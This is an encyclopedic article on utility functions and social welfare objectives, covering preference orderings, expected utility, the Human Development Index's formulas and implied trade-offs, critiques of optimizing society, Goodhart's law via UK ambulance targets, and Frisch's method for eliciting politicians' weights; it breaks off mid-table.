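# Utility functions and the formal specification of what a society should optimize

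## Preferences, utility functions and social objectives

A utility function assigns each option a number, with better options getting higher numbers. Economists mostly use such functions to describe the choices of a single person or firm. A utility function can also state a goal for a whole society. The options are then the conditions the society might be in, and the best policy is the one that leads to the condition with the highest number. Welfare economists have written functions of this kind since the 1930s, planners have tried to estimate them for real governments, and researchers who study systems of many interacting parts have used them to judge how those systems perform. "Objective function" is the general name for any function that a procedure maximizes.

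Anyone who writes a social goal as a utility function must specify matters that ordinary political language leaves open, such as how much schooling is worth a given loss of income and how much each person's loss counts. Critics doubt that these matters have a single right answer where people deeply disagree.

### Orderings

The raw material is a comparison between two options, without any numbers. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), wrote x R y for "x is at least as good as y" in the eyes of whoever does the choosing. If x R y and y R x both hold, the chooser is indifferent; if only x R y holds, she strictly prefers x. Arrow then assumed two axioms:

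- Completeness: for every x and y, x R y or y R x (or both).
- Transitivity: for every x, y and z, if x R y and y R z, then x R z.

A relation that satisfies both is a preference ordering, a ranking of the options from better to worse with ties allowed.

Completeness requires that any two options can be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. A ranking with gaps like hers is a partial order.

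The best-known defence of transitivity is that intransitive preferences can cost a person money. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A. A dealer sells her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle until her money runs out. This works only if the collector will keep paying for swaps regardless of the earlier ones, and a collector who saw the pattern might well stop.

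Some failures of transitivity also seem reasonable. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Many economists still treat full transitivity as a condition of rationality. For a government, the practical reason is that if its ranking runs in a circle, there is sometimes no best option to choose.

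### Numbers that carry only rank

A function u represents an ordering if u(x) > u(y) exactly when the chooser strictly prefers x to y. For a finite list of options, such a function always exists, because u(x) can be the number of options on the list that are no better than x.

A utility function may not exist when the options form a continuous range. Suppose a person choosing between bundles of two goods always prefers the one with more of good 1, and considers good 2 only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents this "lexicographic" preference (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Preferences*). Each possible amount of good 1 would need its own interval on the number line, to hold the bundles that differ only in good 2, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is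 impossible because the fractions are countable and the amounts of good 1 are not. So a person who gives one continuous goal absolute priority over another has a clear ranking that she cannot express by giving each option a single number.

If a utility function represents a set of preferences, many other functions represent the same preferences. For example, many functions can represent a town's preferences for an empty site if it ranks a hospital above a school and a school above a park.

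| | Hospital | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function u | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Function v | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Function w | 100 | 99 | 1 |

All three functions represent the same ordering. The two gaps are equal under u. Under v, the hospital is far better than the other two options, which are close together, and under w the hospital and the school are nearly as good as each other. The ranking gives no reason to choose one row over another, so these numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters and the sizes of the gaps mean nothing.

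Adding up these numbers is therefore a mistake. Suppose a neighbouring town, which will share the site, ranks the school first (3), the park second (2) and the hospital last (1). If the first town uses u, the school wins with a total of 5 against 4 for the hospital. If it uses v, the hospital wins with 101, even though neither town's ranking has changed.

### What one lottery adds

In the 1930s many economists concluded that they only needed to know how people rank their options. They rebuilt their analysis on preferences and stopped linking utility to pleasure. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern almost immediately brought measurable utility back for choices under risk, in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

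They use a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. We give the hospital a utility of 1 and the park a utility of 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the numbers a temperature scale assigns to freezing and boiling. The town then chooses between the school for certain and a lottery that yields the hospital with probability p and the park otherwise. We raise p until the town is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.8, the lottery's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the school's utility is also 0.8.

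The gap between school and park (0.8) is now four times the gap between hospital and school (0.2). This ratio means that the town will risk the school for a chance of the hospital only at odds better than four to one. A new scale that runs from 20 to 70 puts the school at 60 and keeps the same ratio, with gaps of 40 and 10. Function v no longer fits, because it implies indifference at a probability of about 1 per cent.

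The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rests on four axioms about preferences over lotteries: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if lottery L is better than lottery M, then L mixed with any third lottery is better than M mixed with the same lottery in the same proportion. A chooser who satisfies all four axioms behaves as if she maximized expected utility, and her utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

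Critics attack the independence axiom most, and their attack has some force when the chooser is a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. If a planner is indifferent between benefiting one person and benefiting another, the theory requires the planner to be indifferent between either choice and a fair coin toss. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

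According to the encyclopedia article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, the theorem's utilities are cardinal, meaning that differences between them carry information, only where lotteries are concerned. A town may settle on 0.8 because it likes the school nearly as much as the hospital, or because it hates gambling, and the number doesn't show which. The utilities also don't allow interpersonal comparisons, which are judgments that one person gains more, or is better off, than another. Each person's 0 and 1 are set by convention, so if Ann and Bob both have a utility of 0.8, it doesn't follow that they are equally well off.

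### Four things that go by one name

So far "utility" has described choice, but another tradition uses the word for well-being. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou complained that some of his colleagues used "utility" both for the satisfaction a thing gives and for how strongly people desire it. These can differ, since people sometimes want things that then disappoint them. Pigou kept the word for satisfaction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's function instead represents what a person would choose, whether or not the choice does her any good.

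A utility function can also be a goal that someone gives to a machine or a planner, in which case it need not describe anyone's preferences or measure anyone's well-being. The textbook on artint.info calls the design of such goals "utility engineering". An education authority that wants effective teachers, but maximizes student ratings because they are observable, may get high ratings without more effective teaching.

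Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right thing to do is whatever brings about the greatest total well-being. It needs measures of well-being that can be added across people, which neither the town's ranking nor its lottery provides. An agent can maximize an objective function without being utilitarian, as a ministry does when it maximizes forest cover and has no view about total well-being.

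The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which health services use to compare treatments, shows how easily these uses are confused. A year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0, and analysts place other conditions on the scale using lotteries like the one above. The number starts as a description of choice, but a health service treats it as a measure of how well patients live, and then makes cost per QALY its planning criterion. If it counts a QALY the same whoever receives it, it also adopts a utilitarian assumption. Sighted people tend to give blindness a low number, partly because they think of having to relearn how to live. This makes a year of a blind person's life count for less only if the description of a choice is treated as a measure of value, a step that needs its own defence.

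### The social welfare function

Setting a goal for a society requires a set of alternatives to rank, which Arrow called social states. In his strictest definition, a social state lists the goods each person has, the labour each person does, the resources in each line of production, and collective activities from municipal services to "the erection of statues to famous men". The legal scholar Matthew Adler points out in *Well-Being and Equity* that human beings must simplify these descriptions to be able to rank them, and that much work on taxation describes each person by consumption and leisure alone, without health or friendships. In practice, a social state therefore describes a society only in the respects that the objective function takes into account, and whatever the description omits cannot affect the ranking.

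Economists in the late 1930s who refused to compare one person's gain with another's could rely only on the Pareto principle, which approves a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Most policies hurt someone, so the principle usually can't settle whether to adopt them. Even when everyone can gain, a choice may remain. In Arrow's example, a government can, under the usual assumptions, abolish a tax on a single commodity and redistribute income so that everyone gains. But many redistributions would do this, each with different people gaining most, so the government needs some way to rank the resulting social states.

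Abram Bergson (1938), in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics*, supplied the missing piece, and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. Their social welfare function ranks social states by how well each person fares in them. Its usual form is

W(x) = W(U₁(x), U₂(x), …, Uₙ(x)),

where x is a social state and Uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i in that state. W may be any rule for turning the list of utilities into one number. Suppose Ann and Bob are the whole society, and suppose, for the moment, that their utilities are comparable.

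| Social state | Ann | Bob | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| y | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| z | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |

A planner who adds the utilities chooses y, one who looks only at the worst-off person chooses x, and one who multiplies the utilities chooses z. Adler stresses that the utilitarian sum is only one of many possibilities.

The planner's problem is then to maximize W(x) over the states x that are feasible given the society's resources and technology. If z is not feasible, the planner who multiplies chooses x. This formulation separates the ethical question of which W to use from the factual question of which states are feasible. Arrow noted that it does not require measurable social welfare, since any function that ranks the states in the same order has its maximum at the same state. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* credits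 Bergson with showing that most of the conditions for a maximum were common to schools that differed mainly over the ideal distribution. If W rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses, a state cannot be the maximum while such a gain is still feasible, whatever else W contains.

It is harder to say where the Uᵢ come from. Bergson and Samuelson wanted to use only individuals' preference orderings, which, by the argument above, cannot be added or compared. Most economists think Samuelson lost the long dispute over this. The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more favourable to him. According to it, he and Bergson meant to construct the Uᵢ from the orderings using principles of fairness, and such constructions are logically possible. One of them defines each person's utility as the fraction of all the society's goods that she would find exactly as good as her own share.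 This fraction depends only on her own ranking, yet it can be compared with her neighbour's. Choosing to compare people by this fraction is an ethical judgment, and Bergson and Samuelson never said which principle of fairness they would defend.

Arrow used "social welfare function" in a different sense, to mean a procedure that turns many individual rankings into one social ranking. Calling this procedure an "aggregation rule" avoids confusion. His theorem shows that no such rule can meet a few mild-looking conditions together for every set of individual rankings.

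### Interacting agents and contested goals

The form "maximize W(x)" assumes that a planner can choose the social state x directly. Societies are complex systems, with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can infer by studying each part separately. When a city widens a road to shorten journeys, for example, the shorter journeys attract more drivers and the road fills up again. A planner in such a system chooses rules rather than x itself, and the next state depends on the current state and on what every agent does under those rules.

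Researchers who study complex systems often score a system's whole history, W(x₀, x₁, …, x_T), instead of a single state. A function of the final state alone would give the same score to two fishing policies that leave the same stock of fish after twenty years, even if one allowed steady catches and the other caused a collapse and a slow recovery. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied systems of many learning agents, called the objective function of a whole system its world utility.

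Better models of traffic or fish would still leave some disputes unresolved. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, without points, judges or an end to the season. Different teams bowl for speed, direction, swerve or spin, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs plays the game best.

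For Gallie, such a concept credits somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, whose importance people can reasonably rank differently, and it can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the concept and has some grasp of their criteria. Gallie added two conditions to answer the objection that the parties are simply using one name for different concepts. All parties must trace their use to an example whose authority they all accept, and their rivalry must plausibly sustain or improve the original achievement.

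Democracy was one of his cases. It may mean primarily the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, equal access to office, or the continuous participation of citizens. In terms of objective functions, this is partly a dispute about weights, which set how much each goal or person counts relative to the others. Suppose country P scores 9, 5 and 3 on the three aspects and country Q scores 5, 7 and 8. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, P leads 7.0 to 6.0. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, Q leads 7.2 to 4.6. People who agree on every score can therefore still disagree about which country is more democratic.

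Gallie thought a points system for his championship would be difficult, if not impossible, to run, because no general principle decides which of two teams has done best in its own way. This is an argument against a common score that all the supporters must accept, but the supporters of fast bowling can still write down exactly what they value, and a political party can do the same with its own W. A goal is contested when informed people dispute its meaning or weight for reasons that more facts would not remove. Whether a minimum wage costs jobs, by contrast, is a question for evidence, however heated the debate.

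Anyone specifying a society's objective must choose what the function measures and how to weight each thing it measures. She must then combine the interests of different people, including people not yet born and populations whose size depends on the policy. Once she has specified the objective W, she still has to search for a good state among institutions that affect one another, and turn the social goal into incentives for agents with their own goals. Some goals cannot be fully ranked, so she also needs a way to choose without a full ranking. Somebody will also ask, perhaps before any of this, what right she has to settle the formula.

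## Choosing what the function measures

To maximize health, a minister needs a measure of it that somebody can observe and compare across social states. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has used to rank countries since 1990, measures health by life expectancy at birth. This is roughly the age newborns would reach on average if today's death rates stayed the same. Statisticians can estimate it for nearly every country. But a treatment that spared millions of people the daily pain of arthritis without saving any lives would not change life expectancy.

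### From a value to a variable

Nobody can add years to dollars, so every indicator needs a common scale. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for each indicator and then compute

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | UNDP's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | No country fell below 20 in the 20th century; 85 is a realistic aim for many |
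| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years | Societies can subsist without schools; 18 years usually means a master's degree |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years | 15 is the projected maximum for 2025 |
| Income per head, adjusted for prices | $100 | $75,000 | Much subsistence production goes unrecorded; income above the ceiling should not count |

Some of these limits are based on history, but the income ceiling is a judgment about how much is enough. Nine countries, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, had incomes above it in 2023, so more income can't raise their scores.

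UNDP also takes the logarithm of income before it applies the formula, because it expects an extra dollar to do less for a rich person than for a poor one. As a result, a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much to the index (about 0.105) as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000. Most people would accept the direction of this adjustment, but its exact size is harder to defend because many other curves also flatten as income grows.

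Fairness is more difficult to turn into a number, partly because people use the word for different things. A citizen may call her country unfair because the courts take bribes or because a few families own most of the land. UNDP's inequality-adjusted version of the HDI covers only how health, schooling and income are spread across people. For each of them, statisticians compute

A = 1 − g/μ,

where μ is the ordinary average and g is the geometric mean (for n people, the nth root of the product of their amounts). Suppose two people have incomes of 1 and 9. Then μ is 5, g is 3 and A is 0.4, so UNDP would cut the income index by 40 per cent. If both had 5, there would be no cut.

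This formula comes from a family of measures that the economist Anthony Atkinson published in 1970. A parameter ε sets how heavily low amounts count, and UNDP uses ε = 1. With ε = 2, the same two incomes, 1 and 9, would produce a cut of 64 per cent. UNDP can't determine the right ε from income surveys, which only measure the incomes.

The adjusted index also doesn't show whether the same people do badly in health, schooling and income, because UNDP takes its data on the three from different sources. Many people would consider this overlap central to fairness. A country whose poorest citizens are also its sickest and least educated can get the same score as one where these misfortunes fall on different people.

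### Two invented countries

UNDP combines its three dimensions as follows:

HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3).

This is a geometric mean. Before the 2010 report, UNDP used the arithmetic mean, which adds the three indices and divides by three. In an arithmetic mean the indices are perfect substitutes, so a gain of 0.1 in the income index offsets a loss of 0.1 in the health index, however poor the country's health already is. UNDP changed the formula to remove this feature.

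Two invented countries, Aster and Birch, show how much the choice of mean matters. Aster is very poor, but its people live fairly long and go to school. Birch has twenty times the income and much worse health. UNDP also changed some indicators and limits in 2010, so the table applies both means to today's indices.

| | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 72 | 52.5 |
| Expected schooling (years) | 12.6 | 9 |
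| Average adult schooling (years) | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Income per head | $400 | $8,000 |
| Health index | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Education index | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Income index | 0.209 | 0.662 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.536 | 0.521 |
| Geometric mean | 0.465 | 0.510 |

Aster's health index is (72 − 20)/(85 − 20) = 0.8. Its education index is 0.6, the average of 12.6/18 = 0.7 and 7.5/15 = 0.5. Its income index is ln(400/100)/ln(75,000/100) = 0.209. Aster scores higher than Birch on the arithmetic mean but lower on the geometric mean, because its very low income index reduces the whole product. Even complete knowledge of both countries therefore can't determine which is more developed until somebody chooses which mean to use.

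UNDP then sorts countries into categories, with "high" human development starting at 0.700. It derived the boundaries from the spread of the indicators across countries in 2004–2013 and has kept them since its 2014 report. According to Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026), India entered the high category when its score rose from 0.699 to 0.700 between 2024 and 2025, while its rank stayed at 127th. When UNDP adjusted India's score for inequality, it fell to 0.490, a change about two hundred times as large as the one that moved India into the high category.

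### The price of a year of life

Suppose Aster's life expectancy falls by a year. The extra income that would bring its HDI back to the old level is the formula's implicit money value for a year of life. Economists call this kind of exchange rate a marginal rate of substitution.

For the geometric mean it is easy to derive. Let y be income per head and L life expectancy. An extra year raises the health index by a fraction 1/(L − 20) of itself. An extra dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1/(y × ln(y/100)) of itself. The HDI stays constant when these proportional changes cancel, so

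value of a year of life = y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20).

The implied price of a year of life is about $11 in Aster, or 2.7 per cent of income, and about $1,080 in Birch, or 13.5 per cent. Birch is 20 times as rich as Aster, but its implied price is 100 times as high. With the arithmetic mean, the price would be about 10 per cent of income in every country, or $41 in Aster and $815 in Birch.

Martin Ravallion, who then directed development research at the World Bank, did this calculation for the countries in the 2010 report in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). The implied value of an extra year of life was lowest in Zimbabwe, at $0.51, less than 0.3 per cent of the country's average income in 2008. The next lowest was $5.51, in Liberia. In the richest countries the value reached about $9,000, roughly a tenth of income. The richest country's average income was 460 times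 the poorest country's, but the implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher. A Zimbabwean policy that raised income by 52 cents per person a year and shortened the average life by a year would have counted as progress on the index.

The formula gives such a small number for Zimbabwe because ln(y/minimum) shrinks towards zero as income approaches the minimum, and Zimbabwe's income was just above the minimum in use at the time. The value of longevity fell in all but eight of the 169 countries, and Ravallion also found that the switch of means, rather than the new limits, caused most of the fall.

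Some difference between rich and poor countries is easy to defend, because if a dollar does more good in Aster than in Birch, fewer dollars will make up for the same loss. That argument already applies to the arithmetic version, where the value stays at a tenth of income. The geometric version introduces a separate difference in how many points an extra year of life adds. The year adds 0.0051 in both countries with the arithmetic mean, but 0.0030 in Aster and 0.0052 in Birch with the geometric mean. According to *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, the economist Sudhir Anand objected to this because he thought an extra year should count the same in a poor country as in a rich one.

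Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index against its critics, thought these money values were irrelevant to the HDI and even incorrect to calculate. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that Rodríguez had also criticized the old index for its constant trade-offs, a criticism that makes sense only if trade-offs matter. Rodríguez has a point as long as people read the HDI as a rough summary of how countries are doing. But once a government tries to maximize its HDI, the money values become a rule for choosing policies. Aster's ministers would then have to approve any project that took a year off life expectancy and raised income by somewhat more than $11 a head.

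To fix the HDI's trade-offs, Ravallion proposed an alternative index from a family devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* accepts that its trade-offs are more sensible, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. People have intuitions about both trade-offs and rankings, and a formula that fits one set may conflict with the other. Longevity isn't the only component to which the HDI gives a surprising value. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new HDI valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. On a World Bank blog, Ravallion (2011) asked UNDP to argue openly for such priorities if it held them, instead of letting them follow from how it had combined the components.

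An index gives no weight to anything it has no indicator for. If Birch cuts down a forest and sells the timber, its HDI goes up. In 2026 UNDP introduced a separate Nature Relationship Index, which covers whether people have access to nature and whether they respect and protect it. NDTV Profit's *Human Development Stalls At Historic Low As Poorest Nations Fall Further Behind* reports almost identical average scores for countries at the bottom and the top of the development scale, 0.62 and 0.61. The second index makes the HDI's omission visible, but a government that wants a function to maximize still has to decide how much forest is worth how much income.

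### Three limits of optimization

Better indicators would help with some of these problems, but Cesare Carissimo and Marcin Korecki, two researchers at ETH Zurich, think that others come with optimization itself. In *Limits of Optimization* (2023), they define optimization as choosing an object x from a set M so that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M, where M is a model of the world and f is the objective function.

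Carissimo and Korecki's "object limit" concerns the gap between M and the world. Physicists can match some measurements to twelve decimal places, whereas researchers studying how IQ relates to success in life consider a correlation above 0.5 strong. The mathematics of optimization works equally well on a bad model, so carrying out the optimization doesn't reveal that the model is bad. They add that even a very good model of a society may not be enough, for two reasons.

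A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all n steps. The motion of a single planet around a star isn't like this, because an astronomer can calculate its position in a thousand years without working through the days in between. To predict an irreducible process, a planner has to simulate it and stop after some number of steps, and she can't be certain that everything important happens before then. For example, if she simulates a pension system for 40 years, she may recommend a design that collapses in year 41.

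The other reason is that societies are open systems, meaning they lack precise boundaries and factors outside the model influence what happens. A model of a fishery may include the fish, the boats and the price of fuel, but leave out a foreign fleet that arrives five years later. The planner has to leave some things out to get a model she can use, and those things don't affect her calculation even if they determine the outcome.

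Both points are objections to any claim to have found the best policy for all circumstances. They are weaker objections to a planner's claim that policy A will probably do better than policy B over the next 20 years. Irreducibility concerns the exact state of a system, while planners often care about averages, which can be much easier to forecast. A life insurer can't predict which of its customers will die next year, but it can estimate fairly well how many will. Carissimo and Korecki also give no test for whether a particular economy is irreducible. Openness seems the more serious problem in practice, since a planner can't assign a probability to something she hasn't thought of.

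The "objective limit" is that somebody has to choose f. If she chooses it by optimizing, she needs another objective function to rank the candidates, and then another to choose that one, so at some point she has to make a value judgment. If she has several goals and won't weigh them against each other, optimization can only narrow the options to those where no goal can be improved on without setting back another. Carissimo and Korecki also worry about how optimizing affects people's thinking. Trust and friendship are hard to quantify, so someone who wants to optimize has a reason to prefer a description of society that leaves them out, and may come to think of society in terms of the goal she picked. Their example is profit, which appeals to people as a goal because it is easy to quantify. They add that nations shape their politics and laws around gross domestic product (GDP), a measure of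 an economy's total output.

The "process limit" is that optimizing can change both M and f. Carissimo and Korecki imagine somebody looking for the heaviest fish in a large aquarium by taking the fish out one at a time to weigh them. The search changes the fish's weights, because some swim about in agitation, some defecate and others start to overeat. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has a similar effect on people. It is meant to find the best students, but students who know about it study the test's format, some cheat, and families with money pay for tutors. A high score then reflects wealth as well as ability, so the exam no longer selects for what its users intended. This limit seldom matters in pure mathematics, where searching for the lowest point of a curve doesn't change the curve.

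### Helbing's case against optimizing society

Dirk Helbing, a physicist who studies traffic and social systems and who helped Carissimo and Korecki with their paper, goes further than they do. In *Society Is Not A Machine, Optimization Not The Right Paradigm!*, published on Edge, he attacks the idea of a "wise king" who collects enough data to predict the world and control it in the best possible way. He writes that optimization might work if we knew the right goal function and if the world changed slowly and were predictable and simple enough, but he thinks none of these conditions holds.

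Helbing (2019), in *Digital Revolution at a Critical Point*, makes two claims about the goal function. The first is that no science can tell us whether to maximize income per head, sustainability, peace, lifespan or happiness. This seems right, and it fits what Gallie wrote about endlessly disputed concepts, but it doesn't rule out a government choosing a goal by vote and then optimizing for it. The second claim is that a goal function is one-dimensional, so whoever pursues it will neglect everything else. Helbing blames the pursuit of national product per head for the climate crisis. He doubts that a different goal would do better, because neglecting the other goals would eventually cause a bigger problem than the one being solved.

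This confuses a function's output with its inputs. The HDI is a single number calculated from health, education and income, and a function can have a hundred inputs. Helbing's argument is stronger if he means that planners tend to discover a missing input only after leaving it out has done damage. The forest in Birch is an example, since UNDP introduced its nature index in 2026, 36 years after the HDI.

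An optimum goes out of date when conditions change quickly. UNDP's 2025 report used data for 2023, so a government guided by it would have been reacting to conditions two years old. The usual remedy is to optimize again, as a navigation app does when a road closes. Whether that works depends on how quickly people can measure the system and respond, relative to how quickly it changes. An ambulance dispatcher can redo her plan every few seconds, but a school reform takes more than a decade to show its full effects. Helbing argues that connecting the world makes its complexity grow faster than our data and computing power, which would make the problem worse over time. His essay gives no measurements to support this.

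His best example on predictability is the phantom traffic jam, which forms on a busy road without a visible cause such as an accident. He says that a central controller couldn't prevent these jams even if she could read every driver's mind, but that driver-assistance systems that respond to local conditions in real time can. This is a good argument against planning each car's movement from a control room. It is a weaker argument against objective functions, because the engineers who design these systems are also trying to optimize traffic flow. They are choosing a rule for drivers instead of a plan for the whole road, but they can still compare two designs by how well traffic flows under each.

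Planners can maximize expected value when they know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities, as in the lotteries of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They can't do this when an open society produces an invention or a crisis that nobody foresaw. In those cases it makes sense to keep reserves and try several approaches at once, as Helbing recommends.

Helbing proposes co-evolution, adaptation and resilience as an alternative to optimization. He writes that nature experiments and the better solutions spread faster, but this leaves open what makes a solution better. In biology, the variants that spread are the ones that leave more descendants, and these can include dangerous viruses. In a market, the products that spread are the ones that sell. Resilience, the ability to recover from a shock, leaves the same question open, since dictatorships and drug cartels can have plenty of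 it. Wanting hospitals to be resilient but not cartels already involves ranking social states.

Helbing could answer that the standard needn't be a single formula, since different cities could use different standards and revise them as they learn. Carissimo and Korecki similarly describe evolution and the economy as processes whose results people may judge desirable afterwards. Judging results afterwards has the advantage that nobody can aim at the score in advance. But Helbing also wants to build incentives that promote social and environmental goals at the same time, and whoever designs them must decide how much to reward cleaner air and how much to reward new jobs. That decision raises the same trade-offs that Ravallion found in the HDI.

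### Goodhart's law and the eight-minute ambulance

The exam that sends students to tutors is an example of Goodhart's law. Discussing monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. People now use the law more broadly to mean that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target.

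The mechanism is simple. Write a school's, hospital's or student's score as

score = real achievement + everything else that raises the score.

Before anyone attaches rewards to the score, people have little reason to work on "everything else", so differences in scores mostly reflect differences in achievement. Afterwards, people put their effort wherever points are easiest to gain, so a ten-point rise may be all achievement, all distortion or some of each. The law doesn't imply that real achievement falls. Achievement can rise alongside the distortion, and how much of each occurs is an empirical question.

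After the United Kingdom devolved powers to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, its countries kept a common target for ambulances to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Only England made the target part of its "star ratings", a public ranking that embarrassed services which missed it. This created a natural experiment on the effect of penalizing services for missing a target. *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus* explains that the eight-minute limit was based on the needs of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital.

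Only England met the target. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the other countries missed it by so much that the English system would have publicly named their services as failing. They conclude that performance measurement has an effect only if it is designed to damage the reputation of poor performers. The comparison covers only a few countries, which may also have differed in funding and geography, so it can't fully isolate the effect of the ratings. But the same target plainly achieved little where services didn't face the threat of embarrassment.

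Some of England's reported success came from altered records. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected English health services at the time, found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of calls should change smoothly from one minute of response time to the next, while altered records have too many calls just under the limit and too few just over it. Corrections are easiest to hide when a crew was only slightly late, so they probably don't account for all of England's lead. Most likely, many ambulances did arrive sooner and the published figures exaggerated the improvement.

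The target also distorts priorities even when everybody records the times honestly. As an objective function, it gives each call a 1 if the ambulance arrives within eight minutes and a 0 otherwise, so an ambulance that is one minute late scores the same as one that is an hour late. Suppose two patients are 9 and 10 minutes from the nearest ambulance. If a dispatcher moves a vehicle so that one patient waits 7 minutes and the other 25, the average wait rises from 9.5 to 16 minutes, but compliance with the target rises from zero to 50 per cent.

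Cardiac arrests make up less than 5 per cent of the ambulance workload, and for many years services paid little attention to what happened to patients after the crew arrived. In the consensus study, clinicians, managers, researchers and members of the public gave priority to a wider set of measures, including patient safety and how accurately staff judge the urgency of a case. A service that is good at one of these may be bad at another, so anyone ranking services on the wider set has to decide how much each measure counts.

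## Finding the weights from interviews, past decisions and planners

A government that wants low unemployment, stable prices and fast growth has to decide how much of one it would give up for more of another, and it can't get the answer from any statistic. Economists have looked for these weights in politicians' interview answers, governments' past decisions, and criteria that planners set themselves.

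### Frisch's preference function

The economist Ragnar Frisch developed the fullest plan for asking politicians about their preferences. In *Cooperation Between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences* (1971), he proposed that politicians and econometricians together write down a "preference function", an objective function that scores each combination of, say, unemployment, growth and inflation.

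The preference function belongs to whoever actually decides, whether that is a parliament or "a junta of powerful men", and each party in a parliament can have its own. Unlike a social welfare function, it need not depend on how each person fares. If a parliament doesn't care what happens to prisoners, for example, their welfare is not part of its preference function.

The French economist Maurice Allais objected to letting the political authorities decide what a society prefers. Frisch, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, answered that nobody had yet invented any other way to steer an economy. Some authority has to decide in the end, and he took its existence as his starting point. This is reasonable for an adviser, but it means the weights have no more moral standing than the authority that supplied them.

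Frisch divided the work into three stages. The economist first guesses the function from what he knows of the country's politics. He then interviews the politicians to improve the guess. Finally, he feeds the function into a computer along with a model of the economy, and takes the resulting plan back to the politicians. If they complain that it leaves too many people out of work, he gives unemployment more weight and computes a new plan. They repeat this until the politicians are satisfied, or until he tells them politely that they can't have everything they want at once.

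The last stage is useful because a politician may not realize what her answers imply until she sees a plan based on them. But if the economist changes the weights whenever she dislikes the result, he may end up with weights that merely justify the plan she already wanted. They would still describe her preferences, but would give her no independent reason to think the plan was good.

Frisch hoped that the procedure would force each party to publicly admit the consequences of its position. Parliament would then spend most of its time negotiating a compromise function. He called the usual practice of debating measures one by one "prehistoric".

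### From two packages to a weight

The variables in the function should be things that people can have opinions about without training in economics. For each variable, the interviewer sets a good value, called the "preferred" bound, and a bad value, called the "deferred" bound. The bounds must be far enough apart for the difference to matter, but close enough for people to imagine both. For example, nobody can say what they would give up for a national product 500 times today's.

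The interviewer then offers two packages, each containing a value for the same two variables. The politician says whether she prefers the left one, the right one or is indifferent. The table shows a possible series of questions about unemployment and growth. The answers are invented but fit a result Frisch reported from a real interview.

| Question | Left package | Right package | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
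| 1 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | Right |
| 2 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 2% growth | Left |
| 3 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 4% growth | Right |
| 4 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 3% growth | Left |
| 5 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 3.5% growth | Indifferent |

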